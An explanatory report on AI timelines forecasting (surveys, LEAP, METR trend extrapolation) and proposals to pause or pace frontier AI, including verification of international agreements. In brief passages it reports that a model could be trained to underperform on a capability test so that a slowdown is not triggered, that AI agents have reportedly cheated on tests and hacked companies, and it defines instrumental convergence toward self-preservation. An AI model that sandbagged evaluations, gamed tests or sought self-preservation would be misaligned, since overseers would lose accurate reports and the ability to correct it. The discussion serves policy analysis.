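# How Public and Expert Judgements of AI Progress Affect the Prospects for Slowing It Down

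## What is being judged, and what slowing AI would mean

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time and the work of building its successors. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, do that work. Since 2023, researchers, public figures and eventually the companies' own heads have argued for slowing it so that safety research and lawmaking can keep up. Whether anyone could slow it depends partly on chips, treaties and inspectors, and partly on what people believe about AI. A slowdown means losing money and perhaps a lead over a rival, and few will accept those losses unless they think AI is moving quickly towards something dangerous or at least disruptive. Informed people disagree widely about whether it is.

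### Level, rate and date

An argument about "AI progress" may concern how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, or when it will reach some milestone. People conflate these questions, but a view on one implies little about the others. For example, someone can find current models clumsy and still expect them to overcome this within two years.

The time horizon, a common yardstick, shows how the level of AI capability, its rate of progress and the date of a milestone differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that METR's December 2025 estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours,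 above the exponential trend. The estimate is a measure of level, and comparing it with the trend gives a claim about the rate. Predicting a date also requires deciding how long a task an AI must complete to pass the milestone and whether the trend will hold.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 survey in which 64 percent of Americans called AI development "too fast". These respondents were comparing the rate of development with the rate they would accept, which they could do without having any date in mind.

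The milestone in most forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence, which lies further off, means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, and Sarma and colleagues list eight. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and another requires an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

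The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of that gap is the time the economy takes to adopt a capability that already exists in one company's data centre. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

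### Timelines

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date a stated milestone will arrive. Journalists and forecasters often discard much of that information by reporting only the median, the date by which the person thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both give the end of 2034 as their median date for AGI. Ada thinks AGI awaits a discovery that could come at any time, so she gives it the same chance each year until it happens. With a median of eight years, her probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/8), or about 16 percent by the end of 2028. Ben extrapolates a trend that he trusts to within a few years. His distribution is a bell curve centred on the end of 2034 with a standard deviation of three years, which gives about 2 percent by the end of 2028. Ada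 also leaves a one in eight chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2050, while Ben leaves practically none. Both forecasts would appear in a headline as "AGI in 2034". But Ada's probability of AGI by the end of 2028 is about eight times Ben's, so she has more reason to want a way of slowing AI ready by then. She also has more reason to fear that any restrictions would last for decades.

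Timelines also depend on assumptions about policy. A forecaster who expects governments to step in will give later dates than one who expects investment to keep growing, even if they agree about the technology.

### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction, by companies or governments, in how fast frontier AI gains capability. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to slow AI in this way "capability restraint". He distinguishes it from progress in safety and from the ability to estimate how risky the next step is.

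A pause is a slowdown that stops the development of more capable models for a time or until some condition is met. Pacing lets development continue at a limited rate so that safety work can keep up. Opposing camps now use the two terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his follow-up essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and then argues for a pause as soon as possible.

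In practice, the boundary between slowing AI and stopping it is not sharp. A loose cap on the size of training runs slows progress, while a tight one can stop it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats both as versions of one measure. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, lists a temporary pause as its first option for pacing. Leicht (2026), who supports pacing, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means".

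### The letter of March 2023

The first widely noticed demand for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

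Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and, according to The Decoder, three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed the pause letter. No major lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. When the six months ended, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and the institute credited it with starting the worldwide conversation about AI risk in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The signatories also asked for a verifiable pause without saying who would verify it or how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4".

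### Forms of slowdown and what each needs

Later proposals have tried to fill that gap. They differ mainly in how many parties must agree and how much an outsider must be able to see.

| Form | Who must agree | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Company restraint | The company's own leaders | Nothing, unless others are to rely on it |
| Agreed pacing | The frontier companies, with government help; the US and China for a global version | How companies divide their computing power, which models do their research, or how much risk they run |
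| Legal pause | One government at home; the US and China if it is to last | That nobody is training stronger models, openly or in secret |
| Ban on superintelligence | The US and China first, then nearly every other state | Where AI chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on |
| Triggered commitment | Whoever signs in advance | Whether a model has reached the trigger, and then compliance with the promised slowdown |

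Company restraint is the easiest kind of slowdown to start. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that a company can slow only itself, so one that stops alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Anthropic has also promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. This would let others check its promises, though such evaluators can currently warn and publish but cannot stop anything.

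Agreed pacing is meant to bind the companies to common rules. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In one version of the rules worked out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, each company must spend at least 70 percent of its compute (its chips and the data centres that run them) on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so each company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research. A company that hid capability work there would then be funding research that its competitors could use.

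A second version lets companies use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The project notes that sceptics of runaway progress might accept this rule because they would expect it to change little. Its preferred version caps risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a ceiling of, say, 1 percent a month. The project admits that this risk is enormous by aviation standards and that the assessments would be subjective. Leicht objects to the compute rules because limits on inputs, though easy to measure, are in his view fairly easy to game.

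A legal pause could start from the same machinery. A government could order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do so with little preparation. If the United States paused alone, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it would have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of an agreed pause, assumes that a follower starting six months behind would take twelve months to catch up. The figure is longer because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less and less left to learn once the leader stops. Gan borrows this assumption from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not confirm it.

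If both countries pause, each must be able to catch the other cheating in time to respond. Gan argues that this gets harder as the pause goes on, because chips keep accumulating and a country that secretly breaks the agreement could make the same progress in less time. In Gan's example, the time available to respond falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. At month 18.9 it drops below 6.89 months, after which enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, has a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the exact figures are not reliable, but they suggest that a long pause depends on cheap inspection.

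A ban on superintelligence goes furthest. A statement from late 2025, with 134,015 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty for such a ban. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval for runs above 10²². No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside a monitored site. Because better algorithms can substitute for more chips, the treaty would also restrict some research, which is harder to monitor than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people are able to advance the frontier, both of which are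 relevant to monitoring. Scher and colleagues think their design would work if governments adopted it now, but say the political will does not exist.

Any lasting restriction also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new body would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. The 2025 statement instead makes the opinion of scientists and of the public the condition for lifting its restriction, but does not specify how to measure either.

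In a triggered commitment, the parties agree now to slow down when AI reaches a capability they have named. Leading companies already have similar internal policies, in which specific dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators that governments could watch for, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research. The attraction is that Ada and Ben could sign the same text. The weakness is that it is hard to measure whether AI has reached the named capability. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a forum post of September 2026 about a possible company pledge, asks how anyone would know when the condition had taken effect. A company that wanted to avoid triggering the commitment could also train its model to do badly on the test, although the AI Futures Project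 thinks auditors could probably detect this.

### Whose judgement counts

Four groups influence whether a slowdown happens. Forecasters and researchers turn evidence into dates and estimates of risk. Company leaders decide what to train. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. In July, 1,386 of their employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The public votes and answers polls. Elected officials can make a slowdown compulsory, and some already treat recent events as a reason to act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), American state lawmakers called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking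 companies a "warning shot".

Test results influence laws through the opinions of researchers, the public and politicians, and that influence can fail at several points. Two researchers can read the same benchmark and make forecasts that differ by twenty years. A forecast may never reach the public, or may reach it without its stated uncertainty. Voters can want AI to slow down and still choose their representatives based on food prices, and a senator who agrees with them may decide to wait until China acts. AI companies are best placed to know how much of their own research AI now does, but they have commercial reasons not to disclose it. Beliefs about timing seem to affect what people are willing to recommend, at least in simulated exercises. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, the policies participants proposed varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how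 much time they thought they had.

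## How forecasts of advanced AI are made and how far apart they are

Most published dates for AGI come from researchers who ask many people for probabilities and combine the answers, or from forecasters who extend a measured trend, such as METR's time horizon, until it reaches a milestone. The results are far apart. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models of computing power centred on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047. By November, one forecasting group expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. Part of the gap comes from differences in forecasting method and is not evidence about AI itself.

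### How a survey turns answers into a date

The 2047 figure comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that invitations reached 18,459 working addresses and 2,778 people, or 15 percent, responded. The researchers offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague about the survey's subject so that people with strong views on AI's future would not be especially likely to accept.

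For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a whole probability distribution. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a lopsided curve that starts at the present and trails off into the future. Its shape is set by two numbers, which are too few to make it pass through every set of three points, so the fitted curve misstates some people's beliefs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. However, the combined forecast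 barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points.

Choosing how to combine the curves is harder. Averaging the years doesn't give a useful date, because some respondents wrote "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. The mean raw answer for when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every occupation was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each future year, and used the year in which this average passed 50 percent as the headline date.

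A mean of probabilities gives a confident minority a lot of influence. If three people give a milestone a 2, 10 and 90 percent chance by 2040, the mean is 34 percent, although two of the three think it unlikely. In the survey, the median respondent gave a 2 percent chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years, while the mean was 12 percent. For later years, people who think the milestone is very remote pull the mean down, and it doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843.

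The mean also changes little when a very small probability becomes much smaller. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1 and 10 percent have a mean of 5.5 percent. If the first forecast were 0.1 percent instead, the mean would only fall to 5.05 percent. Combining the forecasts by the geometric mean of their odds would give a larger drop, from about 3.2 percent to 1.0 percent. But that method fails on this survey because many respondents answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, and one such answer can make the combined forecast 0 or 100 percent as well.

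Adamczewski prefers the median of the curves to the mean, though with very low confidence that it is an improvement, and pools the survey's two questions about human-level AI into one. This gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. The 50 percent date is 26 years later than the 2047 date from the same survey. Most of that difference comes from the pooling, because the median and the mean give similar 50 percent dates when applied to each question separately.

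### How wording moves the answer

One of those two questions asked when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other asked when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates for a 10 percent chance were closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

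Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. They note that the two sets of questions differed in more than the key word. People who received the occupations question had first estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Also, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

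Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations forecast as including economic deployment. But both questions came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption explains the gap only to the extent that respondents ignored that instruction. Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have done so.

Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. For the tasks question, respondents who supplied years reached an even chance 17 years ahead, while those who supplied probabilities reached it 34 years ahead. In the raw answers about occupations, the median respondent asked when there would be an even chance said 70 years, while the median respondent asked for the probability 50 years ahead said 10 percent. The years printed in the question may have suggested to respondents what range was reasonable. Grace and colleagues do not know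 which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

Both effects also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, with gaps of more than sixty years between the dates for tasks and occupations, and later dates from respondents who had to supply probabilities. The survey is therefore more useful for tracking changes in forecasts than for fixing a date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which used the same wording, the tasks date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the occupations date from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences answered much like the rest.

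Most readers probably don't see the later date. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the tasks date and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that an official who learns of the survey second-hand will read that AI researchers expect human-level AI around 2047, but not that the same survey could have supported a date 69 years later.

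### Asking a panel to predict itself

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. It is meant to map the full range of views among experts and the public, and the reasons behind them (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's experts are a broader group than the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed. The 277 who answered the second round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in tournaments that score predictions of world events.

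Because the panel stays largely the same, a change in its answers is more likely to reflect a change of mind. LEAP's first round, in the summer of 2025, asked participants to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. LEAP repeated the question in the spring of 2026. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

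LEAP's most unusual feature is that it asks panellists to predict the panel's own verdict on whether a milestone has arrived, which a vote could in principle settle. Nobody has a test for AGI that everyone would accept, and a precise test written today may seem irrelevant in 2040. In its eighth round, LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen.

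This makes the question clearer, but respondents now have to predict their colleagues' judgements as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but expects most of the panel to deny that it has arrived until 2040, should answer 2040. The institute plans to run LEAP for three years, so nobody is likely to hold the vote for the more distant dates.

The device also led the institute to misreport a result. Its first report, in November 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, and the institute reported this as a 23 percent chance that the scenario would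 happen.

An expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23 percent, but the first is sure that "rapid" will not win a majority, while the second thinks it has a 23 percent chance of doing so. The average answer does not show which of these views forecasters hold. Readers on an online forum pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had confused the two measures, and the institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

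Wave 8's question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks directly for the probability of a majority. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

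The 2050 date assumes that advanced AI will arrive at some point, a condition easily left out of a headline. Multiplying the probability for each date by the 80 percent chance of arrival gives a total probability of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The total would pass 50 percent around 2057, several years later than the 2050 date. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions as if one person had given them all.

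### Extending a trend

Extrapolation replaces many opinions with one measured quantity. It requires a current value, a rate of growth and a target. If a time horizon doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*m*/*D*). Solving for the time needed to reach a target gives

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon).

One forecast can start from METR's benchmark. On 8 May 2026, METR put the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, at 80 percent success. A natural target is a month of full-time work, which is 167 hours if a working year has 2,000. That is about 54 times the Mythos preview's horizon, or 5.75 doublings. METR's early work found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent data. AI would reach the target in 23 months, in about April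 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or in 40 months, in about September 2029, if it doubles every seven.

The table shows what happens if one of the other assumptions changes.

| Assumption | 4-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From 3.1 hours to a working month | 23 months | 40 months |
| Target is a working year | 37 months | 65 months |
| Starting horizon is a third as long | 29 months | 51 months |
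| Starting horizon is 20 times longer | 6 months | 10 months |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | 18 months | 32 months |

The different starting horizons are realistic, because the measured horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, the time horizon at 50 percent success is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the starting horizon, so starting at half the true horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time is worse because it changes the length of the whole forecast in proportion.

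The last row of the table concerns the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so starting from a four-month doubling, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. An infinite horizon is absurd if taken literally, but it is reasonable to think that later doublings may be easier, since a person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that people disagree strongly about whether to expect such a curve, and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions.

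They also doubt whether anyone can choose the right target. The AI Futures Project, for which they write, wanted to predict an "Automated Coder", which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No particular time horizon corresponds to that decision, and perhaps no finite one does. A model could do month-long test projects and still fail at work in a large, badly documented codebase.

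By August 2026, the three authors therefore preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An engineer who gets no help has an uplift of 1, so the authors track uplift minus 1, estimate how long it takes to double, and continue the trend until it reaches the level they expect from an Automated Coder. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but nobody can measure it by giving a model a fixed list of problems, and engineers' own estimates of it may be too high.

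The project's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), used several such methods to forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extrapolating engineers' reported uplift gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development AI can automate gave late 2027. A linear trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. The project's full model gave February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that matched a recent estimate by METR of how much AI was accelerating research. The four results are within about a year and a half of each other, but the methods are not fully independent, because two rely on data from or about a single company,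 Anthropic, and the research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model.

Many of the experts whom LEAP surveys evidently do not extrapolate this way. In Wave 8, respondents forecast when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. The best result at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. If that doubled every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours some time in 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. Yet the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Together, the experts' two medians imply that the task length would more than double by the end of 2026 and then take at least three years to grow from 3.4 hours to eight. The experts may have expected growth to slow, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

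### Current forecasts compared

The newest AI Impacts survey is still the one from 2023. A journal published its results in October 2025, so recent papers date them to 2025, although the opinions were already two years old by then. Wave 8 appears to be the latest round of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey to cover the date of AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* report the next two waves, which covered risks and benefits and included a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

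The forecasts from November 2026 give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, will exist before 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) describes how Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

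| Who, and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
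| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

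LEAP's definition in the table comes from the main text of the institute's post. A footnote in the post instead describes the milestone as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a panellist who had it in mind would give a later date.

### How much of the gap is real

The two AI Impacts forecasts are 69 years apart, the clearest case of a gap that does not come from rival views of AI. The respondents belonged to the same population, answered in the same weeks and mostly received their questions at random, so the difference comes from the wording and the preceding questions. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by another 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

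Because these effects are so large, similar dates from two surveys don't necessarily mean that the experts agree. The AI Impacts date is 2047 and LEAP's is 2050, but LEAP's milestone is easier in one important respect, because it excludes physical work. LEAP also surveyed its panel two and a half years later, after AI had advanced a great deal. Both differences should have made LEAP's date earlier. It may be later because LEAP's milestone requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of a majority. LEAP's panel also includes many economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower change than the people building the models do.

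The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project is harder to explain by differences in definition. The project's second milestone requires AI to beat top experts, while LEAP's requires it to beat the 90th-percentile professional, so the difference in required ability should make the project's date later than LEAP's. LEAP's other conditions push its own date later, because a company could have such a system for some time before selling it cheaply enough and convincing most of a panel.

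Those conditions would have to account for a very long delay. The project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of its milestone before 2028. LEAP's experts give about a 20 percent chance of theirs by 2039, after including the chance that AGI never arrives this century. If the experts shared the project's view of the technology, they would have to expect more than a decade to pass between a company building AI that beats the best experts at nearly everything and most of the panel agreeing that AGI was on sale. Some may expect that, but it is unlikely to be the typical view. Most of the roughly two-decade gap probably comes from a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

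The six months between the forecasts explain a smaller part of the gap. Sentinel's latest revision moved its date by about three years, and a shift of that size would take LEAP's median from 2050 to 2047. The largest recent shift in a big expert survey was 13 years, between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. That would take LEAP's median to 2037, still a decade after the project's date. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most groups' recent forecasts have been too slow, so a move to an earlier date would not be surprising.

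Individual forecasters can quickly revise their forecasts in either direction, so the size of the gap depends on when it is measured. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the median date of the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August and to December 2030 by January 2026. The project's forecasts then moved earlier during 2026. At the start of that year, Kokotajlo's forecast was several years closer to LEAP's than it was in November.

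Two other differences are hard to quantify. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The LEAP question, as the institute reports it, has no such condition, so some of LEAP's later dates may reflect expected restrictions. The forecasters also differ. The project's update has six authors, who work on the subject professionally and may have chosen it because they already expected AGI soon. The make-up of a larger group matters too. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

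Forecasters disagree even when they answer the same question in the same format at the same time. Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show this for the researchers who were asked, in October 2023, how likely it was that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 20 years. The median answer was 30 percent, but 15 percent of respondents said 4 percent or less, and another 15 percent said 75 percent or more. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

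A published median with a range around it can hide this disagreement. LEAP's range from 2039 to 2065 describes how uncertain the typical expert is, so a panel whose members all agreed could still have a range that wide. For the pooled AI Impacts questions, Adamczewski reports a median forecast of a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048, with the middle half of respondents' forecasts running from 1 percent to 60 percent. Some of that spread comes from differences in question wording, but the raw answers suggest that much of it does not. The researchers seem to have underestimated how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task, 44 percent answered "Not much" and only 10 percent "A lot".

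## Why forecasters disagree, and what changes their minds

If forecasters disagreed only because they had answered different questions or read different evidence, a few weeks of discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a participant's conclusion. The questions had to resolve by 2030.

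The discussions hardly changed anyone's forecast. At the end, the worried group's median forecast was a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The participants expected the answer to one of their best crux questions to narrow this gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic evidently thought AI could do great harm, but expected any disaster to come much later. Much of the dispute was therefore about pace. The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the typical argument may be easier to settle. But the result is still discouraging for anyone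 who hopes to build support for a slowdown by argument alone.

Some experts may be sceptical of catastrophic AI risk because they don't know the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

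Field infers that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. That may help, but people also skip the safety literature because they already think its concerns are silly, and a single survey can't show whether the unfamiliarity or the dismissal came first. The superforecasters in the institute's project spent weeks on the arguments and still ended with estimates near zero, so ignorance of the arguments can't fully explain the disagreement.

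Different values don't seem to explain much either. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used several language models to break down conversations about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It found little moral disagreement. On existential risk, speakers differed over whether designers determine how a complex system behaves or it develops behaviour nobody intended. On jobs, they differed over whether theories based on earlier technologies apply to AI. Guests on a popular podcast have reason to present their values as widely shared, so the method may miss some moral disagreement. But arguments about timelines are also mostly about causes, and four causal questions recur.

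### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Sceptics doubt that a model that completes a five-hour test task could do five hours of someone's job. A test task comes with full instructions and a way to check the answer, while an employee often has to find out what the client wants and whether the result is good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* applies this objection to the time horizon. Of the 170 tasks in METR's suite, 66 take a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven are complex AI research tasks that take at least eight hours. The other 97 come from one collection of software tasks, so flaws in that collection would distort most of the curve.

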